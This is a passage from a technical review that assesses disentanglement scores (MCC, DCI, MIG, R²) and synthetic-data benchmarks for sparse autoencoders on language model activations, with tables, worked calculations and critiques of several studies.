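For the second result, the linear map is invertible only if there are as many features as factors and no factor is a linear combination of the others. An SAE's larger code can predict every factor linearly and also contain any amount of unrelated information. The argument for all four scores extends to this case in a weaker form. With a linear probe, each factor is still a multiple of one feature, but nothing follows about the features the probe does not use.

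The condition on importances is also easy to violate. Some measures average how much a feature improves predictions, so a feature that helps on some inputs and hurts on others can have zero importance even though the probe uses it. Eastwood and colleagues note that SAGE, which they apply to neural network probes, may have this problem. Random forests have a suitable built-in measure but are not invertible. The theorems therefore do not strictly cover the D and C scores in the paper's experiments.

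The theorems also require scores of exactly 1. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that when some scores are below 1, the lowest one indicates what kind of recovery has failed. This is a reasonable way to read the scores, but no theorem bounds how far a code with D = 0.95 can be from the factors.

### Experiments on MPI3D and Cars3D

Eastwood and colleagues tested the scores on two image data sets with known factors. MPI3D-Real has about a million photographs of a robotic arm holding various objects, with seven factors such as object colour and camera height. Cars3D has about 17,500 rendered images of cars, with three factors. The researchers compared learned codes with two artificial codes made from the factors, one by adding noise and the other by mixing them linearly.

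The table shows results for MPI3D with neural network probes. For comparison, the last column gives D with random forests.

| Code | D | C | I | E | S | D with random forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors with added noise | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Linearly mixed factors | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE, a VAE with stronger regularisation | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.7 | 0.39 |
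| Image classifier trained on ImageNet | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.001 | 0.84 |

The artificial codes behave as the theory predicts. Noise lowers I but leaves the factors separate, while linear mixing lowers D and C but leaves I and E at 1. Among the learned codes, the β-VAE separates the factors much better than the VAE, although their explicitness is almost the same. The pattern on Cars3D was similar, but the difference in D between the β-VAE (0.27) and the VAE (0.18) was smaller.

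The choice of probe can change which representation has the higher D. With neural network probes on MPI3D, the β-VAE has a higher D than raw pixels, but with random forests the pixels score 0.84 and the β-VAE 0.39. On Cars3D, pixels have the higher D with either probe. Few people would call raw pixels a disentangled representation of an image's contents, so a high D alone does not show that a code is useful for interpretation.

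The E score depends on the size of the code. For autoencoders on MPI3D, it rose from 0.72 with 10 features to 0.93 with 500, while the I score rose only from 0.99 to 1.0. A linear probe on a larger code has more parameters and predicts better from the start. The E score also depends on how one measures capacity, although switching between a linear and a logarithmic scale mostly preserved the ranking of the codes.

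Eastwood and colleagues also trained simple probes on MPI3D to solve 14 new tasks from 30 learned codes. Half of the tasks were to predict a random weighted sum of the factors, and half were to decide whether a factor was above its median. The average performance of neural network probes had a correlation of 0.96 with E but only 0.15 with D. For random forests, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.80.

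The high correlation with E is partly due to the design. E is higher when simple probes can predict the factors from a code, and in the new tasks simple probes had to predict simple functions of the same factors. The result supports E as a measure of how easy a code is to use, but it does not show that individual features have separate meanings.

### Choosing a score for a claim

The table lists the class each score tests for when its conditions hold. Even a score that suits the claim can be wrong, for instance when the factors are correlated.

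| Score | Target class | What it needs | Faults that need not lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation MCC, Pearson | Permutation and scaling | Factor values for a sample of inputs | Meaningless features left over after matching |
| Activation MCC, Spearman | Permutation and increasing or decreasing elementwise changes | The same | The same, and distorted scales |
| Dictionary MCC | Permutation and scaling of atoms | The true dictionary or one from another run | Inaccurate codes; surplus atoms |
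| R² | Affine | Factor values and a linear probe | Mixed or split factors |
| D | Permutation and elementwise changes, together with C and I | Factor values and a probe with importances | Split factors; missing information |
| C | The same, together with D and I | The same | One feature that serves several factors; missing information |
| I | None alone | Factor values and a flexible probe | Mixed or split factors |
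| E | Invertible linear maps, together with I | Factor values and a series of probes, starting with a linear one | Missing information; linear mixing |
| MIG | Permutation and elementwise changes | Factor values and estimates of mutual information | One feature that serves several factors |

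## How disentanglement scores give wrong verdicts

A disentanglement score can mislead even when researchers know the true factors and calculate the score correctly. Joshi and colleagues tested for this by constructing encoders directly from the factors instead of training them. A trained encoder may score badly because of a flaw in either the encoder or the score. With a constructed encoder, they know exactly how each feature depends on the factors, so any error comes from the score or from having too few samples.

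They combined nine types of encoder with data in which the factors were independent, correlated or functions of one another. With two factors, typical examples are:

| Encoder | Example of its features | Relationship to the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled copy | 2z₂, −z₁ | One feature per factor |
| Distorted copy | z₁³, z₂³ | One feature per factor, on a different scale |
| Mixture | z₁ + ½z₂, ½z₁ + z₂ | Every feature depends on both factors |
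| Dropped factors | 2z₁ | z₂ is missing |
| Duplicates | z₁, −2z₁, z₂, 3z₂ | Several copies of each factor |
| Copies and extras | tanh z₁, z₂³, z₁z₂ | One feature per factor, plus a mixed one |
| Large mixture | Four different weighted sums of z₁ and z₂ | Every feature depends on both factors |
| Distributed code | sin z₁, cos z₁, sin z₂, cos z₂ | Each factor has its own group of features |
| Noise | Random numbers | None |

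Joshi and colleagues consider activation MCC, R² and D all reliable when there are as many features as factors and the factors are independent. Outside this case, even a rescaled copy of the factors can score below the maximum. When one factor was the cube of another, D fell below 1 because a flexible probe can predict either factor from either feature, and it divides the importance between the two features. The drop was largest when there were few factors.

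### Correlated factors

Suppose two factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the encoder is the mixture in the table. The covariance of each feature with its matched factor is 1 + ρ/2, and the feature's variance is 1.25 + ρ, so

MCC = (1 + ρ/2) / √(1.25 + ρ).

With the same encoder, MCC is 0.894 when the two factors are independent, 0.989 when their correlation ρ is 0.9, and 0.999 when ρ is 0.99. MCC rises because the factors become almost the same variable, so a weighted sum of them is almost a multiple of either.

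Joshi and colleagues state that MCC approaches 1 for an entangled encoder as ρ approaches 1 or −1, but this needs an exception for features whose weights cancel. For example, an encoder that rotates the factors by 45 degrees has a feature proportional to z₁ − z₂, which becomes almost unrelated to both factors when they are strongly positively correlated. The encoder's MCC falls from 0.707 at ρ = 0 to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9, and approaches 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. In their experiments with random mixtures, however, MCC rose towards the score of the rescaled copy, and the bias was stronger with more factors.

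D was close to zero for almost any mixture. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative, since an invertible mixture preserves all the information about the factors. But D is meant to detect features that mix factors, as these do. The low score is an error only if the claim is about recovery up to an affine map, which R² tests. Joshi and colleagues also expect a good score to vary with the condition number of the mixing matrix, the ratio of its greatest to its least stretching. But the condition number does not measure mixing, since the 45-degree rotation has the lowest possible value, 1, and mixes the two factors equally.

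The mutual information gap has the opposite problem from MCC, because it can give a correct representation a low score. For a rescaled copy of five or more factors, the score dropped from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. Correlation makes the feature for one factor informative about the others too, which narrows the gap between the most informative feature for each factor and the second most informative.

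### Entanglement that an average hides

Correlated data also lead some methods to learn entangled features. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and body height. A VAE normally assumes that its features are independent, so if it gave each of these factors its own feature, it would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur. Träuble and colleagues prove that a model with this assumption can perfectly match data with correlated factors only if its features are entangled.

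They tested this by training VAEs on image data sets in which they had correlated one pair of factors, with 180 models for each data set and correlation strength. In one set of 3D shapes, the pair was object size and viewing angle. At high correlations, one feature typically followed the direction in which size and angle increased together, and another followed small deviations from it. Yet the usual disentanglement scores, calculated over all factors, showed no clear trend with correlation strength, whether or not the test data were correlated.

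A score for individual pairs of factors did show the problem. Träuble and colleagues linked a feature to a factor when the feature's importance for predicting that factor exceeded a threshold. For each pair of factors, they recorded the highest threshold at which links still connected the two. A higher value means the factors are harder to separate.

| Correlation in the training data | Size and viewing angle | Median of the other pairs |
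|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Strong | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was smaller on images of simple 2D shapes, where the value for position and orientation rose from 0.11 without correlation to 0.17 with the strongest correlation.

When Träuble and colleagues restricted the standard scores to the two correlated factors, D revealed the entanglement, while the other scores showed a weak trend or none. They attribute the failure of the scores computed over all factors partly to averaging. For example, suppose six features represent six factors, but two of the features mix the same two factors equally. D is 0.87 over all six factors but 0 over the two mixed factors alone. A drop from 1 to 0.87 is easy to miss when scores also vary with the random seed.

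Later comparisons of methods still rely on the D score. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022), Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models to test a method that does not assume the factors are independent. It assumes only that any value of one factor can occur with any value of another, however rarely. They report relative improvements in D of up to 61% over standard methods. A higher average D does not by itself show that the method separated the correlated factors, because the gain could come from other factors.

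### Dropped factors

In another test by Joshi and colleagues, the encoder kept m of ten independent factors, each in its own feature, and dropped the rest. MCC was 1.0 for every m. R² was correctly about m/10, because no probe can predict the dropped factors from features that are independent of them.

MCC stayed at 1.0 because it was averaged only over matched pairs. Counting each unmatched factor as zero and dividing by ten would also have given m/10. This failure is easy to fix, but when a code has fewer features than factors, a published MCC means little unless the paper gives the denominator.

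Joshi and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of how D behaves when factors are dropped. In the appendix, they offer a proof that D stays at 1, because a dropped factor gives no importance to any feature. But in their experiments, the plots show D falling steadily as factors are dropped, and a separate sweep over the numbers of features and factors shows the same pattern.

The scaling of the importances probably explains the difference. Tree-based probes usually report importances that sum to 1 for every factor, including those they cannot predict. If each dropped factor spreads its importance evenly over the m remaining features, then

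D = (m/10) · log₁₀ m.

This gives 0.86 for nine features, 0.35 for five and 0 for one. If a dropped factor instead has zero importance everywhere, as assumed in the proof, D is 1 in all three cases. Neither convention makes D a sound test for missing factors. Under the first convention, a single feature that represents one factor perfectly gets a D of 0, even though it doesn't mix factors.

Dropping a factor can also be harmless. When one of the ten factors was the cube of another, nine features determined all ten, and both R² and D stayed near 1. But when one factor was a function of two others, as voltage is the product of current and resistance, the scores fell as if the encoder had lost independent information. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current score detects this kind of redundancy. This is more a limitation of the probe than of R² itself, since a sufficiently flexible probe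 with enough samples can learn to multiply two features.

### More features than factors

Joshi and colleagues studied codes that have more features than factors, as most SAEs do. They increased the number of features while keeping five independent factors and 1,000 samples. Only the encoder with duplicate features had stable scores on every metric.

For the distributed code, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two features per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though each factor was still fully recoverable from its own group of features and D stayed near 1. An SAE that splits a concept among many features would score similarly. The low MCC correctly shows that no single feature represents the concept, but it would be wrong to conclude that the code doesn't contain it.

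For the large mixture, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although every feature still mixed several factors. This is probably because a larger collection of random mixtures contains some that are nearly pure. With seven or eight random directions in a five-dimensional space, the one closest to a given axis typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with that axis. With 50 directions, the similarity rises to about 0.90. A probe can rely mostly on the nearly pure features, so each of them appears to encode mainly one factor.

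The same search for a good match should raise MCC to about 0.9, and R² is 1 because the mixture preserves all the information. All three scores can therefore be high for a code in which no feature was built to represent only one factor. However, the problem depends on the ratio of features to factors, and with 20 factors and 40 features, MCC and D still separated the mixture from the disentangled encoders.

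### Scores for pure noise

Random features should score about zero. Their R² is about zero if the probe is evaluated on new samples, but their MCC is higher because it uses the best match among many chance correlations.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. If a feature and a factor are independent, their correlation in n samples has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The probability that it exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly like exp(−t²/2). Among m features, the largest correlation should therefore be near the point where m·exp(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln m). The noise floor is then

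√(2 ln m / n).

When there are many more features than factors, matching one factor leaves nearly all the features available for the next, so every factor gets a match of about this size. Averaging over more factors does not change the result.

Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when m/n is above 0.1. But their own formula depends on n and the logarithm of m, not on the ratio:

| Features (m) | Samples (n) | m/n | Noise floor |
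|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 300 | 13.7 | 0.24 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.020 |

Two rows have the same ratio, 0.5, but one noise floor is more than ten times the other. Lowering the floor to 0.05 takes about 6,700 samples for a code with 4,096 features and only about 8,900 for one with 65,536. The rule, at ten samples per feature, would require 40,960 and 655,360 samples.

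Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise, at m/n = 0.5 with as many features as factors. They list 0.48 as the formula's value for this case, which implies ten features and 20 samples. Their other three comparisons also fit ten features, with 100, 50 and 10 samples. If the number of features was fixed, m/n changed only because n did, so these comparisons cannot show that the score depends on the ratio rather than on n alone.

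Even a sample size of 20 is too large to explain an MCC of 0.83. For Gaussian data, the largest of ten chance correlations averages about 0.42 at that size, and the expected MCC cannot be higher. Joshi and colleagues attribute the excess over the formula's value of 0.48 to the formula's approximations and to the heavier tails of correlations in small samples, but the exact distribution gives a value below 0.48. An MCC of 0.83 would be typical of about four samples, so they may have calculated the score on a small held-out part of the data.

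The experiment is good evidence that MCC is inflated in very small samples. The formula also supports caution when searching thousands of features with a few hundred labelled examples, because an MCC of 0.24 can then arise by chance. Neither suggests that noise makes an MCC of 0.8 untrustworthy when it is obtained with 4,096 features and 8,192 samples.

### Baselines and controls

Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting every score for a null encoder, one whose output is random or constant, with the same numbers of features, factors and samples. This measures the noise floor without relying on the formula. For an SAE, though, the random features should be as sparse as the real ones, because rare events produce larger chance correlations. Suppose a concept occurs in three of 300 texts and each of 4,096 random features is active on three. Typically, more than a hundred features will share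 one text with the concept, which gives each of them a correlation of 0.33 with it. There is also a 56% chance that some feature will share at least two texts, which gives a correlation of 0.66 or more. The formula gives only 0.24. Shuffling the SAE's codes among the texts preserves their sparsity but breaks any real connection with the concepts.

A null encoder can reveal chance matches but not the inflation that correlated factors cause, because its features are unrelated to all of the factors. Detecting that inflation requires an entangled control, which deliberately mixes the known factors, has the same number of features as the code under test, and is evaluated on the same data. If the control and the trained encoder both have an MCC of 0.98, the encoder's score is no evidence of disentanglement. The control covers only the kind of mixing that the researcher built into it.

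Matching the number of features also matters when comparing two encoders, since a larger code can have a higher D without separating the factors any better. Researchers can train SAEs of equal width, but they usually cannot match that width to the number of true concepts, because nobody knows that number for a language model.

Another precaution is to test on data in which the factors vary independently, even if they were correlated in the training data. Correlation between factors then no longer raises the MCC. Such data can exist for size and viewing angle, but not for nested concepts such as dog and labrador.

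Using several scores helps when they disagree, but agreement is weaker evidence, as the large mixture shows.

None of these checks can replace stating the equivalence class before choosing a score. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. R² avoids distortion from correlation only because it ignores mixing, so it cannot support a claim about individual features.

Joshi and colleagues also tested only continuous factors. They left out binary ones, which matter for language models because most labelled concepts in text are either present or absent. Nor did they examine how often trained encoders resemble the ones they constructed, so their experiments show that these errors can happen but not how common they are in published results.

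## Tests on synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows a language model's true atoms, so a direct test of recovery needs artificial activations. Researchers choose a dictionary, draw sparse codes, add up the atoms weighted by those codes, and train an SAE on the sums alone. They can then compare the SAE's atoms and codes with the true ones.

Tests on synthetic data use activations built as sparse sums of fixed directions, so if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails, the reason can't be that the activations lack this structure. An SAE that passes may still fail on a language model whose activations are structured differently. The designer must also choose how many concepts there are, how often each occurs and which occur together, and nobody knows these things for a language model.

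### SynthSAEBench

Many earlier tests used fewer than ten independent concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger standard data set with 16,384 true atoms in 768 dimensions, about 34 of which are active at a time. The atoms are nearly random directions, and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion concepts would overlap to a similar degree in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

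The codes imitate three properties of language:

- Frequencies are Zipfian, meaning that a few concepts are common and most are rare. They range from 40% of activations down to 0.05%.
- Of the atoms, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which every parent has four children and there are three levels below the root. A child can be active only when its parent is, and never together with a sibling.
- Concepts are also correlated across trees, but only weakly. The chosen settings give a typical correlation of about 0.05 between the Gaussian variables that decide which concepts are active, so most of the dependence comes from the trees.

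The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect SAEs for language models always to have fewer features than there are concepts. This makes perfect recovery difficult, because narrow SAEs are prone to feature hedging.

The tests used three main scores. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. Dictionary MCC is an average over the SAE's own 4,096 atoms, so the 12,288 unmatched true atoms do not lower it. Random atoms would score about 0.15. F1 measures how well each feature detects the concept whose atom it most resembles.

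Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, with averages of 15 to 45 active features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but poor explained variance, which was highest for matching-pursuit SAEs despite their poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed almost alike. In a variant with deeper trees, they scored between the Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs on all three measures, while the standard SAE with a penalty on the coefficients did poorly on all three. For a later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of these five types on the same data, and nearly all had an MCC between 0.56 and 0.79.

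The highest F1 of any SAE was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts, so the activations contain enough information for a much better detector. Changing the number of active features did not close the gap, because reducing misses increased false positives and vice versa, as in the first-letter experiments on Gemma Scope. As the number of active features rose in Chanin's audit, F1 fell for every SAE type except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at about 25 to 30 active features. MCC, in contrast, rose gently or levelled off.

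Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in SAEs and their training, not in the hypothesis that concepts are linear directions. The experiment shows that SAEs can fail even when the hypothesis is true. It can't show that the hypothesis holds for language models, where the SAEs could be flawed and the hypothesis false. They also call the benchmark a lower bound, arguing that an SAE that fails on it has little hope of working on a real model. This follows only if real activations are at least as hard to decompose as the synthetic ones, which nobody has measured.

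### Why better atoms can reconstruct worse

When a concept at the bottom of a tree is active, so are its three ancestors. An SAE that merges the four atoms into one, as in the dog and labrador example, saves three coefficients and can use them elsewhere. If the number of active features is fixed, merged atoms may therefore give a better reconstruction than the true ones.

The smaller groups in a Matryoshka SAE discourage such merging because general concepts reduce a small group's error most and so get their own features. However, the losses for the different groups affect the same atoms, which limits how far the full SAE can reduce its own error.

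The benchmark may suit Matryoshka SAEs unusually well, because their groups end at features 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096, while the levels of the trees contain 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 concepts. Matryoshka SAEs still led in the variant with deeper trees and two children per parent, although that variant also had 128 roots. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues report a similar pattern on real activations in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs on language models. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than others on existing proxy scores but much better on tests of disentanglement.

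A matching-pursuit SAE adds one atom at a time, like orthogonal matching pursuit, and has no separate encoder. It subtracts each atom's contribution but, unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, doesn't refit the earlier coefficients. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested it with 25 active features and between 256 and 1,536 dimensions. As the number of dimensions fell and atoms overlapped more, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance even though its MCC and F1 fell, while the other SAEs explained less variance.

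A rough calculation shows how a search can explain variance through chance overlaps with a dictionary unrelated to the data. Among 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of 0.13 with it. Subtracting its contribution removes 0.13², or about 1.7%, of the variance. If every later step removes the same share of the remaining variance, 25 steps remove about 34%. The figure is 19% in 1,536 dimensions and about 70% in 256. These estimates are somewhat too high because later steps find weaker overlaps.

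This complicates the case for more powerful encoders. Optimising every code separately helped Choi and colleagues recover their synthetic dictionaries. A multistep encoder also helped Nelson and colleagues, whose SAEs had as many atoms as the true dictionary. In SynthSAEBench, the SAE has no feature for three quarters of the true atoms, so a search may use the available atoms to approximate the missing ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions in this test but not the width of the SAE, so the test does not show whether width is the cause.

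### High explained variance with few true atoms

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the mismatch in width between the SAE and the true dictionary. They generated data from 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, activating each atom independently, with an average of 20 active at a time. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. They tested one version in which all atoms were equally frequent and another in which the frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.0003% to 6.3%.

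A true atom counted as recovered if some learned atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When the atoms occurred equally often, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered three out of 3,200, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When their frequencies differed, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the atoms and the others only 7 to 9%.

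Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench. The last two columns give the explained variance and the average cosine similarity of the best matches between true and learned atoms.

| SAE | Atoms recovered, equal frequencies | Atoms recovered, unequal frequencies | SynthSAEBench, 20 active | SynthSAEBench, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.897; 0.644 | 0.947; 0.825 |
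| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% | 0.799; 0.322 | 0.891; 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.844; 0.441 | 0.889; 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.773; 0.309 | 0.840; 0.375 |

With unequal frequencies, the gap between reconstruction and recovery arises partly because recovery weights every atom equally, while a concept contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to its frequency. In this distribution, the most frequent 7 to 9% of concepts account for 50 to 59% of all active coefficients, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent concepts, so the TopK SAE may have missed more than half of the dictionary but very little of what was active. The rarer half of the concepts supplies less than 1% of the active coefficients, so learning them would do little to reduce a squared-error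 loss.

Differences in frequency can't explain the failures when all concepts are equally common. But chance overlaps are large in 100 dimensions. The closest of 3,200 random atoms typically has a similarity of 0.34 with a given direction, and by calculation, matching pursuit with such atoms explains about 90% of the variance after 20 steps. An explained variance of 67% is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is right.

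The problem is also hard because its codes have many active atoms for a dictionary of this shape, which may not be true of a language model's. For a random dictionary of this shape, the formula d/(2 log(n/d)) gives a limit of about 14 active atoms for basis pursuit, so it could not recover a typical code with 20 even if the dictionary were known. The same formula gives about 125 for SynthSAEBench, where the average is 34. But TopK's success shows that the equal-frequency data contained enough information to find the atoms. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative codes than a limit on the average does, but they did not test this separately.

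In the table, the Matryoshka SAE comes last on SynthSAEBench, which conflicts with the ranking by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They didn't include a TopK SAE in their comparison, tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data, and gave the Matryoshka SAE an extra loss that revives unused features group by group. Such training choices may matter as much as the architecture. The two measures of atom similarity also differ, since only MCC prevents two features from sharing a match. SAEs with higher explained variance in the table mostly have better atoms too, so reconstruction can sometimes be a reasonable way to rank SAEs, even though it doesn't guarantee recovery.

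### Random baselines on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted SAEs to test whether an SAE needs learned features to score well on the usual language-model metrics. The frozen-decoder SAE keeps its decoder atoms at their random initial values and trains the encoder. The soft-frozen-decoder SAE also trains its atoms, but keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction. The frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random encoder weights and trains only the decoder atoms and activation thresholds.

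The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, 160 of them active on average, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well one feature predicts a labelled concept, where chance is 0.5.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
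| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A fourth score measures how well a language model can use a short description of a feature to predict where the feature is active. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. The best probing result and the best editing result come from different baselines. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. With three seeds per model, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

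The causal editing score also needs a reference point. One edit replaces feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, a frozen-decoder baseline that explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. On Gemma's layer 12, the frozen decoder scored 0.554, which is also close to the score for doing nothing.

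The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE at editing, but its atoms are less random than the name suggests. An atom with the minimum similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline can therefore still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity from 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

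The frozen encoder is a cleaner control for probing, and its accuracy of 0.638 shows that searching tens of thousands of random features gets well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs, and the evidence supports that reading. They go beyond the evidence when they call TopK's success on synthetic data an artefact because frozen TopK baselines were also competitive on Gemma. If the Gemma scores cannot separate learned atoms from random ones, they can't show that TopK failed to learn the right atoms.

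### Which benchmark scores track recovery

Chanin used the 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench to test the benchmarks themselves. He added three damaged SAEs, two with random weights and one with shuffled atoms, and a perfect oracle that had the first 4,096 true atoms and their exact codes. He then built synthetic versions of three tests from the SAEBench suite:

- Sparse probing predicts a concept from the few most relevant features.
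- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the features that matter most to one concept's probe and measures how much more this harms that probe than the probes for sibling concepts.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that confuses two concepts, switches off the features most associated with the unwanted one, and measures how much of the confusion disappears.

A good benchmark should rank the trained SAEs in roughly the same order as their true recovery does. The table gives rank correlations for the 4,096 most frequent concepts.

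| Test | Features used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single concepts | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single concepts | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of concepts | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, but it hardly separates good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 features, accuracy on single concepts was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though their MCC varied widely. On SCR, the perfect oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even with 10 features, where SCR's correlations were positive.

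Some of these correlations may reflect only the number of active features. As that number increased, MCC tended to rise and F1 tended to fall, so any score that increased with it would correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1. TPP with 500 features and sparse probing of single concepts with 16 features both show this pattern.

Chanin also applied two of the damaged controls to a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B:

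| SAE | Sparse probing | Feature descriptions | TPP | SCR | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled atoms | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights, same sparsity | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the atoms left probing and description scores unchanged, because both depend only on when features are active. So neither score can support a claim that an atom points in the right direction. This also helps explain why the model with a frozen decoder had good probing results, because its encoder could still learn.

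TPP and SCR detect shuffled atoms, but Chanin advises against using them. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as SAEs on Gemma-2-2B trained longer. If the Matryoshka advantage that Karvonen and colleagues report depends on these two tests, it is weaker support for the SynthSAEBench ranking than it seems. Causal editing detected both kinds of damage and varied little between repeated evaluations. But it needs a real language model, so nobody can check it against true atoms in the same way.

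### Why smaller tests gave near-perfect recovery

Feature frequency has the clearest effect. Korznikov and colleagues changed only the frequencies between their two data sets, and TopK's recovery fell by more than half. Atoms were also equally frequent in the data that gave Choi and colleagues near-perfect results, and in the Linear Representation Bench, where TopK recovered most of them.

Matching the SAE's width to the number of true features also helps, since it removes the main reason for hedging. But it isn't sufficient, because three of the four SAE types failed on Korznikov and colleagues' data with exactly the right width. In SynthSAEBench, the SAE has fewer latents than there are true features, and some concepts are nested within others, so both hedging and absorption are likely.

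The sign of the coefficients mattered in the ablation by Nelson and colleagues. But the coefficients in SynthSAEBench and in Korznikov and colleagues' data are never negative, so an encoder that returns only positive values is not at a disadvantage.

The effects of size and sparsity are harder to separate. Song and colleagues got their near-perfect result with a dictionary of only 16 atoms, and TopK failed for Choi and colleagues once there were 12 atoms per dimension. But Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE succeeded with 32 atoms per dimension. It had to find only 20 active atoms, compared with about 60 in Choi and colleagues' test, but those atoms interfered with each other more because there were only 100 dimensions. Neither the number of atoms per dimension nor the interference between active atoms is enough to explain these results, and the training procedures also differed.

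Part of the disagreement comes from how each test counts success. If every learned atom had a cosine similarity of 0.79 with its true partner, MCC would be 0.79 but recovery at a threshold of 0.8 would be zero. In SynthSAEBench, a dictionary with three quarters of its atoms exactly right and the rest random would have almost the same MCC, but 75% of its atoms would count as recovered.

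## Agreement between independently trained dictionaries

Researchers have no true dictionary for a language model, so they train several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds and check whether the SAEs learn the same atoms. Changing the seed usually changes only the starting weights.

### Matching and scoring two dictionaries

Each run lists its atoms in a different order, so researchers first pair atoms across runs with the Hungarian algorithm. Song and colleagues measure consistency by the dictionary MCC, the average similarity of the pairs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) instead count the features that two SAEs share. They match encoder weights and decoder atoms separately. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

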